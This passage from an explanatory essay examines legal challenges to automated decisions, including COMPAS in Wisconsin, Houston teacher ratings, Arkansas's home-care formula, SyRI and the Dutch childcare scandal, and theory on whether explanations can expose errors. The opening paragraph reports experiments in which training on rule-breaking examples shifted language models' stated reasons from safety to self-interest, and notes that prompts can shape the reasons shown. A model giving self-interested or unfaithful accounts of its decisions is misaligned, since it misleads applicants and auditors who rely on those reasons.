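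The bank could then ask the model to write the explanation. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this explanation can serve as an account for auditors even if the model writes it after the decision, because accountability depends on the reasons an actor gives to a forum. But in their experiments, extra training on examples of rule-breaking changed the models' stated reasons from safety to self-interest, and instructions in the prompt could bring out or suppress the same pattern. An auditor can learn something about the training and instructions from the stated reasons, but because the bank writes the instructions, it can also influence which reasons the applicant reads.

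The bank would have better evidence if it ran the application again with one fact changed. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the bank would need to run each version many times. In an invented example, the model approves the application in 4 of 50 runs as submitted, and in 43 of 50 with the missed payment removed. The bank can then truthfully write that the missed payment made a large difference, regardless of the model's own rationale.

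The same test can check for influences that would never appear in a letter. Gemma's preference for a formal tone is an average over many applications and doesn't show which people it affected. If the bank rewrites one applicant's letter in formal English and the approvals rise from 4 to 30, the tone probably mattered in that case. But nobody can test every possible wording. To run the test, the bank has to keep the application, its instructions and access to the same version of the model. The developer may withdraw that version before the applicant complains.

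## What happened when people challenged automated decisions, 2016 to 2026

Most people who challenged automated decisions in this period faced software much simpler than a language model. The formula that reduced home care in Arkansas fits on about 20 printed pages. But the people affected often couldn't see the calculation or afford an expert to check it, and the officials who heard their complaints rarely questioned the result.

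### A secret risk score in Wisconsin

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, the risk tool whose maker keeps its formula secret. Loomis scored as high risk on all three scales.

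The report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge still cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, when ruling out probation. The sentences added up to six years in prison and five under supervision.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that nobody could verify the scores without knowing how COMPAS weighted its factors. A defence expert testified that the judge didn't know whether the tool had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. But the Wisconsin Supreme Court said in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) that Loomis had seen the same report as the judge. It listed 21 questions and answers, such as the number of earlier arrests (12), and Loomis could have disputed any that were wrong.

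The court upheld the sentence, partly because the sentencing judge had said the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS. The court's argument about the answers is reasonable for typing errors, which Rudin found to be a real problem with COMPAS. But checking the answers can't reveal a mistake in the software or a badly chosen weight.

The court did restrict how judges may use the scores. A score can't be the determining factor in whether someone can safely be supervised in the community, and every report that includes one must carry four warnings:

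- The company has kept the weighting of the factors secret.
- The tool compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Users must keep checking and adjusting such tools as populations change.

The warning about minorities relied partly on an analysis of about 10,000 defendants in Florida by the news organisation ProPublica. ProPublica found that COMPAS was far more likely to overestimate the risk for black defendants than for white ones, which the company disputed. No defendant could have found this pattern in their own file. The warning gives judges a reason to be cautious, but it doesn't help them work out whether a particular defendant's score is wrong.

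### Houston's teacher ratings

Teachers in Houston had more success challenging a secret score. Their school district rated them with software from the company SAS, which compared their pupils' progress in standardised tests with the state average. The district sorted teachers into five categories using this difference divided by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers with a result below −2 went into the lowest category.

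Suppose the standard error is 1.5 for two teachers. One teacher's pupils fall 2.99 points short of the average, and the other's fall 3.01 points short. Dividing by the standard error gives scores of −1.99 and −2.01, which puts only the second teacher in the lowest category. The difference is meaningless, but the district wanted to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

The teachers' union asked a federal court to stop the district from using the scores to dismiss teachers. They had received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them, but not the code or all the test results behind their scores. The district didn't have the code either and never checked the scores. According to the AI Now Institute's *Litigating Algorithms* (2018), SAS let the union's expert examine the system only under extreme constraints. The expert could not reproduce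 the scores.

In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas concluded that teachers couldn't verify their own scores without the data behind everyone else's. A change to one teacher's data could alter every other teacher's score. The school district admitted that mistakes could happen but would not promptly correct them. To do so, it would have had to pay SAS to repeat the whole analysis.

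The judge relied on an earlier case about two air traffic controllers whom the government had dismissed over drug tests. They won because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested. The judge held that teachers likewise had to be able to test the accuracy of their scores. The district objected that the court could not force SAS to give up its trade secrets. The judge agreed, but said the proper remedy was to overturn the district's policy and leave the secrets intact.

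The court allowed this claim to go to trial, although the teachers had not proved that any score was wrong. It rejected their other claims, including that the scores were too unreliable to be a rational way of judging teachers, because the constitution lets governments use "blunt tools".

The two sides then settled. According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the American Federation of Teachers, the district promised not to dismiss teachers over scores they can't independently test or challenge. It also paid $237,000 towards the legal costs.

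The outcomes in Wisconsin and Houston differed largely because of how much the score had mattered to each decision. Loomis's judge had given other reasons for the sentence, whereas Houston's school district had cited low scores in letters as the reason for dismissal. An organisation that keeps quiet about how it uses a score may therefore be harder to challenge than one that puts it in writing.

### The error in Arkansas's home-care formula

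In January 2016, Arkansas began using a formula to allocate hours of home care under Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. Nurses had previously decided how many hours each disabled or elderly person needed. Now an assessor entered answers to a long list of questions, and the formula calculated the hours.

Lecher (2018), in *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, describes how an algorithm cut care for Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair. Her care fell from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved, and the assessor couldn't explain the cut. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal Judge Orders DHS to Stop Benefit Cuts* (2016), 47% of people in her programme lost hours.

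Kevin De Liban, a lawyer at Legal Aid, sued the state in federal court. One of the plaintiffs was Ethel Jacobs, a 90-year-old woman with advanced dementia whose care the state had cut from 46 hours a week to 35. De Liban learned that there was a formula only after he filed the lawsuit. It used about 60 of the assessor's questions and sorted people into categories with a kind of flowchart. On a handful of questions, a score of three instead of four could reduce someone's care by dozens of hours a month.

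At the trial in October 2016, De Liban asked Brant Fries, the researcher who had developed the formula, to work out Jacobs's category from her assessment. Fries looked over her figures, and after a break the state's lawyer admitted that the software had used the wrong calculation. The state agreed to restore her hours.

The software company had installed a version of the formula that didn't account for diabetes. Fries later reported that this had disadvantaged about 19% of the people in the programme. He didn't consider it an error, because New York used the same version, though he called the other version a slightly better match for Arkansas in his report. The company did admit to a separate mistake in how it coded cerebral palsy, which gave hundreds of people the wrong number of hours, mostly too few.

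Fries applied the official rules to one person's answers and compared the result with the software's. The test was simple, but it required the rules, the answers, someone who understood both, and a court hearing at which the state had to respond. De Liban told the judge that getting that far had taken hundreds of hours of work.

People who used the state's ordinary appeals process had none of this. At one point before the ruling, 196 people had appealed and nine had won. Most of the nine were Legal Aid clients who argued that the state had not followed proper procedure. When officials learned of the cerebral palsy mistake, some suggested in emails that people who hadn't appealed had given up their right to challenge the cuts. Another replied that compensating them "feels like the right thing to do".

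Appeals had failed in much the same way in Idaho, where a new formula cut some people's care budgets by up to 42% around 2011. The state called the formula a trade secret. Officials who heard appeals said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question its results, according to The Markup's *Can a Robot Decide My Medical Treatment?* (2020). A lawsuit by the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that the data behind the formula was so flawed that the state had thrown most of it away. Idaho eventually agreed to change the system.

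### What written reasons changed in Arkansas

Jacobs won only part of her case. In *Jacobs v. Gillespie* (2016), the US District Court for the Eastern District of Arkansas rejected her claims that the state lacked ascertainable standards for its decisions, but agreed that the state had not given her proper notice. The state had to restore her hours until it explained in writing the specific reasons for the change.

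The state began sending people lists of the answers that had changed since their last assessment. It then started using the formula again and cut Dobbs's hours a second time. She appealed, and the state quietly restored her hours at about the time the cerebral palsy mistake became known. De Liban suspects that the mistake was the reason.

The lists could help people find some errors. De Liban knew of an assessor who had recorded that a person had no foot problems because the person's foot had been amputated. Anyone who saw that answer could dispute it. But a person with cerebral palsy could read a list of correct answers and still not discover that the software had processed them wrongly.

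A separate lawsuit stopped the state from using the formula. Seven people sued in a state court in January 2017, claiming the new system had reduced their care by an average of 43%. The state's Supreme Court upheld a temporary order protecting them, according to Justia's *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017). In May 2018 the lower court barred the state from using the formula for anyone until it had adopted the rule properly. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, the court found that the public notice had not described how significant the change was, so the decisive argument was about how the state had made the rule, not about the coding mistakes.

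The press and the legislature played a part alongside the lawyers. *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account from the plaintiffs' side, credits news coverage with making the state fix the errors and reports that the legislature told the state to drop the system.

The state replaced it in 2019, but De Liban said about 30% of previously eligible people lost their eligibility under the new assessment. Three people sued. In 2023 the state settled for $460,000 and promised changes meant to prevent improper cuts, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas.

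### SyRI and the childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government used a system called SyRI to combine personal data from different sources and predict who might commit tax or benefits fraud. Several organisations, including the campaign group Privacy First, went to court to stop the whole system, rather than to correct an individual's risk score.

The Dutch government refused to reveal how SyRI drew its conclusions, even during the hearing. Human Rights Watch (2020) reports that the judges were not persuaded that this secrecy was necessary, and that people under suspicion could hardly challenge the government without the information. In February 2020, The Hague District Court ruled that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It ordered the government to stop using the system.

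The government did not appeal. According to Privacy First, Rotterdam and several other municipalities had already stopped using SyRI in 2019 because of the lawsuit.

The Dutch court required the government to justify interfering with people's privacy, so keeping the model secret weakened the government's case. Secrecy had the opposite effect in the Loomis case, where the Wisconsin court let judges keep using a formula that neither they nor the defendant could see, as long as the judges received warnings.

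In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, parents fought individual decisions for years with little success. From 2013 the tax authority used a self-learning model to choose which claims its staff should check, and one of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud. If a family had made a small mistake, such as leaving out a signature, officials often demanded back all the money it had received, and some families owed tens of thousands of euros.

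Parents who asked for their files sometimes received pages that officials had almost entirely blacked out. Until October 2019, the country's highest administrative court accepted the tax authority's view that the law required full repayment. An explanation of why the model had selected a family would not have protected that family from the repayment rule.

Eva González Pérez, a lawyer who represented parents from the same childminding agency, noticed a pattern in their cases. Journalists and members of parliament then obtained more evidence. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned a month later. It promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. In 2021 the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data.

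### Uber and Ola drivers in Amsterdam

Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola used the GDPR to demand explanations. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for possible fraud. The drivers, most of them British, sued in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. They wanted to know what they had supposedly done and how the software had reached that conclusion. Other drivers asked both companies for the personal data held about them and for information about how software allocated rides and set pay.

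Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the account closures, so the decisions weren't fully automated. A district court largely accepted this in 2021. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, because Uber had not shown that the human review was much more than symbolic. Wachter and colleagues had warned about this problem, and the court addressed it by requiring Uber to prove what its employees had actually done.

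The court ordered Uber to explain the account closures and told both Uber and Ola to disclose more about their automated decisions. Ola, for example, had to provide information about the fraud scores and earnings profiles it gave its drivers. The companies objected that this would reveal trade secrets and help people cheat. The court did not accept this as a reason to tell drivers nothing about decisions that had cost them their income.

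In October 2023 a district court held that Uber owed €584,000 in penalties because it still had not explained enough to comply with the order. The rulings gave the drivers a right to reasons they could dispute, but did not themselves restore the closed accounts.

### Fines for unexplained credit refusals

Data protection authorities can also enforce the GDPR, so customers don't always have to sue. In September 2025 the authority in Hamburg announced a fine of €492,000 against a financial company that had used software to reject several customers' credit card applications despite their good credit ratings. When the customers asked for the reasons, the company did not give them adequate information. Its replies were boilerplate, according to datenschutz notizen, a data protection blog.

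HmbBfDI's *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025) explains that the authority reduced the fine considerably because the company had cooperated and worked to improve its process. The company accepted the penalty. The announcement mentions no compensation for the customers and no new decision on their applications, so the main beneficiaries may be people the company rejects in future.

Berlin's data protection authority had fined a bank €300,000 in 2023, also over an automated credit card refusal. Meike Kamp, who heads the authority, said companies must justify automated decisions "in a valid and comprehensible manner", according to IAPP's *Berlin DPA fines bank over automated decision-making*.

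The Austrian authority went further by restricting the use of a score. The privacy group noyb complained in August 2024 after an energy supplier rejected a customer because of an automated credit rating from the agency KSV1870. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 the authority found the scoring unlawful, imposed immediate restrictions on the processing and ordered both companies to disclose how the scoring worked. The finding applies the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, which treats a score as a decision if another company relies on it heavily.

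These penalties followed complaints, so they don't show how companies usually respond to people who ask for an explanation. A research project led by the University of Sheffield tested this by sending 184 requests for personal data, which included a question about automated decisions, to organisations in ten European countries. It reported in 2014 that 71% of the organisations had failed to deal properly with that question. The study predates the GDPR. Some of the organisations may not have made automated decisions, but they should have been able to say so.

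### A similar dispute in Nebraska

Other states have adopted similar systems despite the Arkansas lawsuits. Nebraska now assesses people with developmental disabilities using a tool from interRAI, the research network that designed Arkansas's formula. Nearly 900 people have lost funding for their daily care, according to KFF Health News' *Nebraska Pioneers AI Program To Remove Medicaid Funding For Residents With Disabilities* (2026), and Ohio and Indiana are also introducing the tool.

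Nicholas Bessey, one of the people affected, has sued Nebraska with help from four non-profit organisations. He wants the court to stop the state from using the process until it is objective and complies with state law and the constitution, according to the National Health Law Program's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State*. Tech Policy Press points out that winning an individual appeal restores that person's care but doesn't change the formula for anyone else.

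### What made the difference

The table compares how five things contributed to the outcome of each dispute.

| Case | Explanation of one decision | Access to the person's own data | Disclosure of the rules | Statistics across many people | Power to compel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loomis | The judge gave reasons, but nobody explained the score | Loomis could check 21 answers | The company refused | They led to a warning about minorities | The court did not use it to open the formula |
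| Houston teachers | General information only | Partial | SAS refused, except for limited access by an expert | They played little part | Decisive: the ruling led to a settlement |
| Arkansas home care | The state gave reasons after the trial, then made new cuts | Needed to recalculate Jacobs's result | Decisive in finding the error | They showed how many people lost care | Decisive: courts restored hours and barred the formula |
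| SyRI | None | Not at issue | The government refused | They played little part | Decisive: the court stopped the system |
| Dutch childcare benefits | Often missing or inadequate | Officials blacked out files | Came late, through outside investigations | The pattern across families was decisive | Parliament did more than the courts |
| Uber and Ola | The main remedy | Ordered by the court | Partly ordered by the court | They played little part | Decisive: the court ordered disclosure and Uber owed penalties |
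| Hamburg credit cards | Its absence led to the fine | Not the main issue | Not the main issue | Several similar complaints helped | Decisive: the authority imposed the fine |

An explanation of a single decision did not expose the error in any of these cases. Most of the people never received a proper explanation, though, so the cases don't show that such explanations are useless. Arkansas comes closest to a test because the state did start giving reasons, but they listed which answers had changed without showing how the formula had used them.

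The cases are also an unusual sample, because they reached the courts or the news after a union, charity or determined lawyer took them on. There is no court judgment if a bank's letter names a missed payment that never happened and the customer corrects it with one phone call, or if a person never finds out that software was involved. A handful of lawsuits therefore can't establish how often explanations help people or how often automated decisions are wrong.

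Even the figure of nine successful appeals out of 196 covers only one programme and comes from the lawyer who was suing it. It doesn't show how many of the other 187 people should have won. To find out, someone would have to recalculate every case with the correct rules, as Fries did for Jacobs.

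## Whether an explanation can show that a decision was wrong

The court cases don't show what a proper explanation could have achieved. Freiesleben and colleagues study this theoretically, asking whether an accurate explanation that the person understands would be enough to overturn a wrong decision. They conclude that it usually would not, though their proof depends on how they define "wrong".

### Two ways to be wrong

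Freiesleben and colleagues call a refusal normatively incorrect if the applicant would have repaid. "Normative" refers to the lender's aim of lending to people who repay, not to law or morality. They call a refusal epistemically incorrect if, given the applicant's true data, the probability of repayment was above the lender's threshold.

Here are three invented applicants, all refused by a lender with a threshold of 70%.

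| Probability of repayment, given the true facts | Lender's estimate | What the applicant would have done | Wrong about the outcome? | Wrong on the evidence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | Repaid | Yes | No |
| 80% | 60% | Repaid | Yes | Yes |
| 80% | 60% | Defaulted | No | Yes |

Nobody can prove in advance that they will repay a loan, so most challenges have to be about the evidence. The paper ranks an error about the outcome as a stronger ground for a challenge than an error in the evidence, but the table shows that either can occur without the other.

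Both definitions hold the lender to its own standards. Someone who thinks that a 70% threshold is too strict, or that the data reflect past discrimination, has an ethical objection, which the paper deliberately leaves aside. It argues that most disputes never reach a court, so the applicant has to persuade the lender, which is easier on the lender's own terms.

### Errors somewhere nearby

People who look for a mistake in an explanation usually compare it with a rule of thumb, such as that a higher income shouldn't hurt an applicant. Freiesleben and colleagues assume the best case, in which the rule of thumb is true, and ask what a conflict with it proves. They examine three pairs:

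- A counterfactual can conflict with the rule that very similar people should get the same decision.
- LIME can conflict with the rule that an improvement in one fact shouldn't lower the score.
- Anchors, a method that finds a set of facts sufficient to fix the model's decision for nearly all similar cases, can conflict with the rule that certain other facts are sufficient for the opposite decision.

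In one example, a model trained on the German credit data refused an applicant who had asked for 1,344, but would have approved a request for 1,382. It makes little sense that asking for more money would help. If both requests deserve the same answer, the model got one of them wrong, but the mistake may be the approval rather than the refusal.

Their proof uses a simple invented example. Each applicant has a single feature, x, which equals their true probability of repayment, and the lender approves anyone above 0.5. The lender's flawed model estimates the probability as 2x if x is below 0.5, and as 2 − 2x otherwise. For five applicants, this gives the following results.

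| x (true probability) | Model's estimate | Correct decision | Model's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.40 | Refuse | Refuse |
| 0.26 | 0.52 | Refuse | Approve |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.74 | 0.52 | Approve | Approve |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Approve | Refuse |

The applicant at 0.20 learns that the lender would have approved someone at 0.26, where the approval is the error. The applicant at 0.80 learns that the lender would have approved someone at 0.74, but here the error is the applicant's refusal. Both counterfactuals are accurate and describe a change of 0.06, but neither applicant can tell from the counterfactual whether the mistake is their own refusal or the approval.

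A conflict between LIME's explanation and the true relationship can prove even less. Around x = 0.60, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as x rises, although the true probability rises, so the estimates are wrong. But the model approves everyone between 0.5 and 0.7, and everyone in that range deserves approval, so no decision in that range is wrong.

Most models make errors somewhere. A lender could accept all of these criticisms and still keep its refusal.

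### How far the result reaches

The proofs cover only counterfactuals, LIME and Anchors. Freiesleben and colleagues believe that other methods would do no better, and they expect a version of SHAP to do worse because it relies on predictions for cases far from the applicant's. Their expectation about SHAP is plausible given what Bilodeau and colleagues proved about it, but they have not proved it themselves.

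One premise overstates what explanations can show. A counterfactual that describes a tiny change may reveal no error, because any pass mark separates people who are almost identical. If the pass mark is 50, a bank may be right under its own policy to refuse an applicant who scores 49.9 and approve one who scores 50. The paper acknowledges that such differences can be justified, as when a lender refuses a 17-year-old and approves an 18-year-old.

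The German credit example also comes from an unusually bad model. The researchers let a decision tree grow without limit, and it classified 68.0% of the test cases correctly. Approving everyone would have been correct about 70% of the time, and a tree with three levels reached 73.0%. The strange result about loan amounts would give a developer a good reason to replace the large tree, even though the applicant couldn't use that result to get the loan.

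Researchers also set different standards for how much an applicant needs to prove. Freiesleben and colleagues look for evidence that should reverse a decision. Huang and Grote ask only for evidence of a serious possibility of error, enough to start a review. A suspicious counterfactual could meet that lower standard. Its value then depends on the review, and the officials who heard appeals in Idaho said they had no authority to question the formula.

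The paper's most important premise is that the lender's data about the applicant are correct, and its ranking of weak and strong evidence depends on this. If the data are false, an accurate explanation can sometimes direct the applicant straight to the error.

### A missed payment that belongs to someone else

Freiesleben and colleagues point out that a lender that searches public records may find information about a different person with the same name. Suppose this happened to the refused applicant in the credit example, who hasn't held their job for long but has never missed a payment. The correct values are A = 0 and B = 1, but the bank's file has B = 0. The bank calculates a score of 30 and refuses the loan. With the correct record, the score would have been 50 and the bank would have approved the loan.

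The bank now tells the applicant that their payment record lowered their score by 25 points compared with someone who scored 70, and that they would have got the loan with no missed payment on record. Both explanations are correct about the model, and anyone who ran the formula could confirm them. Neither indicates that the missed payment belongs to someone else, because the formula only receives the value of B.

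The figure of −25 is a weak clue to the error, because the applicant might assume that it reflects a short credit history. The counterfactual is a much better clue, because it mentions a missed payment that the applicant knows wasn't theirs.

However, the explanation helps only because it names the false entry. If the pass mark were 40, the bank could truthfully write that two years in the same job would have been enough. An applicant eight months into a job might then wait another 16 months without ever learning about the false entry.

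Huang and Grote describe a similar case. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because a wrong or outdated figure in its records shows too much debt for her income. A counterfactual could reveal the error by stating a limit that she already meets. But such errors are random, so no rule for choosing counterfactuals can reliably pick the one that reveals the error. The bank could more easily show her the record and ask whether it is correct.

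Once the bank's letter names the record, the same-name applicant has something to work with:

1. They can ask the credit agency for the full entry, including the account and the date.
2. They can send proof that the account isn't theirs and ask the agency to correct the entry.
3. They can ask the bank to run the formula again with B = 1.
4. If the score is now 50, they can ask the bank to reverse its refusal.

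Applicants don't need to understand the model's formula to show that a refusal was wrong. If the model reverses the refusal when it receives the true facts, a lender that trusts the model can't defend its decision. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that this evidence is sufficient if the model is sound.

The new run matters because some false entries do not change the decision. If the applicant had missed a payment, and the bank's error had instead been to record their long-held job as a short one, the correct score would be 40 and the refusal would stand.

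Naming the source will also matter when AI agents look up records themselves. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that an explanation of an action identify the instruction the agent followed, the source it retrieved and the permission it had.

### When the record is correct

An applicant whose data are correct needs different evidence. One option is to check whether equally good models would have made the same decision. Arbitrary choices in training, such as the random numbers used to start it, can produce models that are about equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell each applicant how much such models disagree about their case.

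Suppose a lender trains 100 equally good models, and 35 would approve an applicant while 65 would refuse. If approval is the correct decision, 65 of the models are wrong. If refusal is correct, 35 are wrong. A lender that picks one of them at random therefore has at least a 35% chance of picking a model that is wrong about this applicant. In general,

probability of a wrong decision ≥ the smaller of the two shares

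The 35% figure describes the lender's way of choosing a model, not the chance that a particular refusal is wrong. If refusal is correct, every model that refused got it right. Still, the split shows that the result depended partly on an arbitrary choice, which is a good reason for an employee to look at the case. The models can also agree on a wrong decision. In the same-name case, all 100 would receive the same false entry, and they might all refuse.

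The applicant can also offer facts that the model doesn't consider. A student accused of cheating with AI might show drafts and a version history. A borrower might show that they missed a payment only because the bank's transfer system failed. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that extra evidence never increases the average number of wrong decisions if the lender makes the best possible use of it, which real loan officers won't always do. The applicant also has to explain why the new facts matter, which probably favours people who argue well.

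| Evidence | If the record is false | If the record is true but the model misjudges the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The data on file | The applicant can find the false entry | It doesn't help much |
| A new run with different data | It shows whether the correction changes the result | It may reveal odd behaviour nearby |
| Results from equally good models | They may all repeat the error | They show whether the refusal depended on the choice of model |
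| Facts outside the model | The applicant may not need them | They can justify a different decision |

Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may give people rights to all of this evidence. The right to express a point of view could cover extra facts, and the right to an explanation could cover new runs and figures on disagreement between models. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling supports access to the data but does not require companies to offer a query tool or train alternative models. Freiesleben and colleagues admit that doing so would cost money and could expose business secrets, but reply that if an organisation can't support people who want to contest its decisions, perhaps it shouldn't automate them.

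### Letting people choose the questions

Huang and Grote also want people to be able to put a limited number of their own questions to the model, because the organisation may not pick the counterfactual the person needs.

Employers rejected Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder, for low-skilled service jobs after he took a personality test. Behm needed to know whether a better test result would have got him an interview. An employer could have told him, perhaps just as truthfully, that more work experience would have got him one. Even if he had been told that a better test result would have been enough, he would still have had to show that his illness affected the result but not his work.

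Methods designed to give useful advice make this problem worse. They leave out race, sex and other characteristics that a person can't change, but testing for discrimination requires varying them. Varying them one at a time may not be enough. A model might reject a woman from an ethnic minority, and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept a white man with the same qualifications. Three yes-or-no characteristics give seven combinations to test, and ten give 1,023.

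In another of Huang and Grote's examples, a health model predicts that Yaojun has a high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. Vegan diets can lead to iron deficiency, so the pattern is reasonable for most people. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" would help him only if he knew enough medicine to see why the pattern doesn't apply to him. Huang and Grote therefore suggest that case workers with legal, statistical and subject knowledge help people choose their questions.

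Such help is expensive. People could also use the queries to reconstruct a model or infer private information from it. In the credit example, three queries would reveal every other applicant's score. Limiting queries reduces this risk but makes people more likely to run out before they find the evidence they need. People could also use what they learn to manipulate their applications, and Huang and Grote note that those who are already privileged are best placed to do so.

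Freiesleben and colleagues assume that the lender wants to correct its mistakes, whereas Huang and Grote assume that the organisation may prefer to hide an error. Freiesleben and colleagues do accept that many real disputes are adversarial, and they leave open who should supply the evidence or mediate. Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg had argued in 2022 that post hoc explanations don't serve their purpose when the two sides have opposed interests. In the credit example, for instance, a bank that wanted to draw attention away from the false entry could choose the counterfactual about the job whenever the pass mark allowed it, without writing anything untrue. It would lose some of that power if applicants chose the questions.

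People challenging a decision would still need to know what to ask. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) cites Ananny and Crawford's 2018 work on the limits of transparency, among others, for the point that most litigants and their lawyers can't audit an AI system for mistakes. This objection is serious when the flaw is in the model, but weaker when an applicant only has to recognise that a missed payment isn't theirs.

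### Explanation or justification

Some legal scholars think that explanations should justify a decision, not describe the technical process behind it. Górski (2026), in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, distinguishes how someone reaches a decision from how they justify it. People expect a judge to give legal reasons, not a record of the brain activity behind the verdict. A Polish judge who consults an expert can't just write that the expert decided the case, and Górski thinks that a bank shouldn't be able to justify a decision just by citing a credit agency's score either. It should give applicants the relevant facts and rules, and an argument that connects them. Without this, Górski argues, explanations are a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply but applicants can't use what they are told.

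Górski cites studies in which lawyers were unsure what to make of the output of methods such as LIME and SHAP. In one study, the lawyers saw passages with the most relevant parts marked, which are harder to use than a sentence about a missed payment. The criticism is therefore more convincing for lists of weights than for counterfactuals.

A justification would not have prevented the same-name error. The bank could write that the applicant's record shows a missed payment, that missed payments predict default and that the law allows lenders to consider them. This reasoning is valid but relies on an incorrect record. The justification would help the applicant by naming the missed payment, but the counterfactual also did that.

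Researchers have proposed checking the reasons for a decision against formal rules. Górski suggests that a language model could write the justification, supported by a set of logical rules for common credit cases. Algocate, a tool Henin and Le Métayer described in 2021, uses stated norms to generate evidence for and against a decision. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, Algocate is difficult to use because someone must first specify all the norms in logical form and rank the strength of the arguments.

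Checking whether a stated reason is lawful could stop a bank from sending a letter that gave the applicant's sex as a reason for its decision. The check would accept a letter that cited a missed payment by someone else with the same name, because a missed payment is a lawful reason. It would also accept a lawful reason that had no influence on the decision, which a language model can easily write. Someone still has to check whether the reason influenced the model's decision and whether the facts in the letter match the record.

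*An Uninterpretable Right* (2025), a VU Amsterdam paper by Engelfriet, objects more broadly that legal explanations assume a decision has causes people can understand and reasons that justify it, while most machine-learned models offer only statistical inference. The paper concludes that counterfactuals can't make a decision legitimate, and that rights to explanation are a "reassuring but ultimately misleading" response. It accepts that explanations can help auditors and proposes a four-part test, the "legitimacy bridge", for whether an explanation is legally adequate. The objection is strong if the dispute is about whether a bank may judge people by statistical patterns at all, but the same-name applicant has a simpler complaint, and a counterfactual can be enough to start it.

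Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) argue in *No right to an explanation* that a general right to an explanation is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, although explanations can sometimes be useful. Other critics would prefer independent institutions to establish that models are safe, much as they do for medicines. Huang and Grote reply that such alternatives give the affected person no role. These alternatives would also miss the same-name error, because nothing is wrong with the bank's model.

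### The case for a right to explanation

Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, calls the right to an explanation one of the most important remedies people have against AI, but fears that the Dun & Bradstreet ruling could turn it into a way of calming them down. Companies select and write the explanations, and they don't have to disclose the formula that an independent expert would need to check those explanations. They can also claim trade secrets and wait for an overworked authority or court to examine the claim. Metikoš would still keep the right, arguing that Article 86 of the AI Act, which the CJEU has yet to interpret, could come to require interpretable models and as much access as possible for critical outsiders.

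How accurate an explanation has to be depends partly on its purpose, as Metikoš and van Domselaar discuss for AI systems that assist judges. An unfaithful explanation is of little use for correcting errors, because the litigant may attack a factor that barely affected the output. If the purpose is to treat people with respect, a plausible reason that they can discuss might be enough, since human judges don't reveal all their private motives either.

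Metikoš and van Domselaar think that respect alone is too low a standard, because a friendly but false explanation can leave an unjust system in place. They want explanations that are faithful, specific to the case and suited to litigants who lack money, time or technical knowledge. They consider such explanations only a first step, and the law doesn't yet guarantee them. In *Comparing the right to an explanation of judicial AI by function* (2026), Metikoš, Iglesias Keller and colleagues found that data protection and AI laws in the EU, Brazil and China often exclude uses of AI that have a large impact on a case.

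The same-name case is a good argument for the right. The bank's staff, the model's developers and an outside auditor could all do their jobs properly and still miss the error, because the applicant is the one who knows that the payment isn't theirs. A letter that names the missed payment shows the claim to the person best able to refute it. BEUC similarly calls meaningful information about a decision the minimum that consumers need to detect mistakes and seek redress.

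However, people can only ask for an explanation if they know there is something to explain. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* points out that Article 22 of the GDPR and Article 86 of the AI Act both require people to know something about an AI system's effect on them before they can get an explanation, which may be what they wanted to find out. BEUC recommends that deployers of high-risk systems explain significant decisions without waiting for a request. If a deployer thinks it doesn't owe someone an explanation, it should have to give its reasons within a short, fixed time.

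BEUC also expects that the right will improve companies' behaviour before anyone complains, because a company that has to disclose its criteria has a reason to drop any it can't defend. The US Senate committee made a similar argument about lenders in 1976. BEUC provides no data on this effect, but Górski offers some indirect support, citing research showing that legal duties are one of the main reasons financial institutions adopt internal rules on explainability. Those rules may improve decisions, but the research doesn't establish that they do.

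In the credit example, a bank that has to name the missed payment in its letter also has to keep track of where the entry came from. It might decide that asking applicants to confirm their records before a decision is cheaper than dealing with complaints afterwards, or it might look for explanations that mention as few disputable facts as possible. A regulator could find out which approach the bank took by comparing a sample of its letters with its files.
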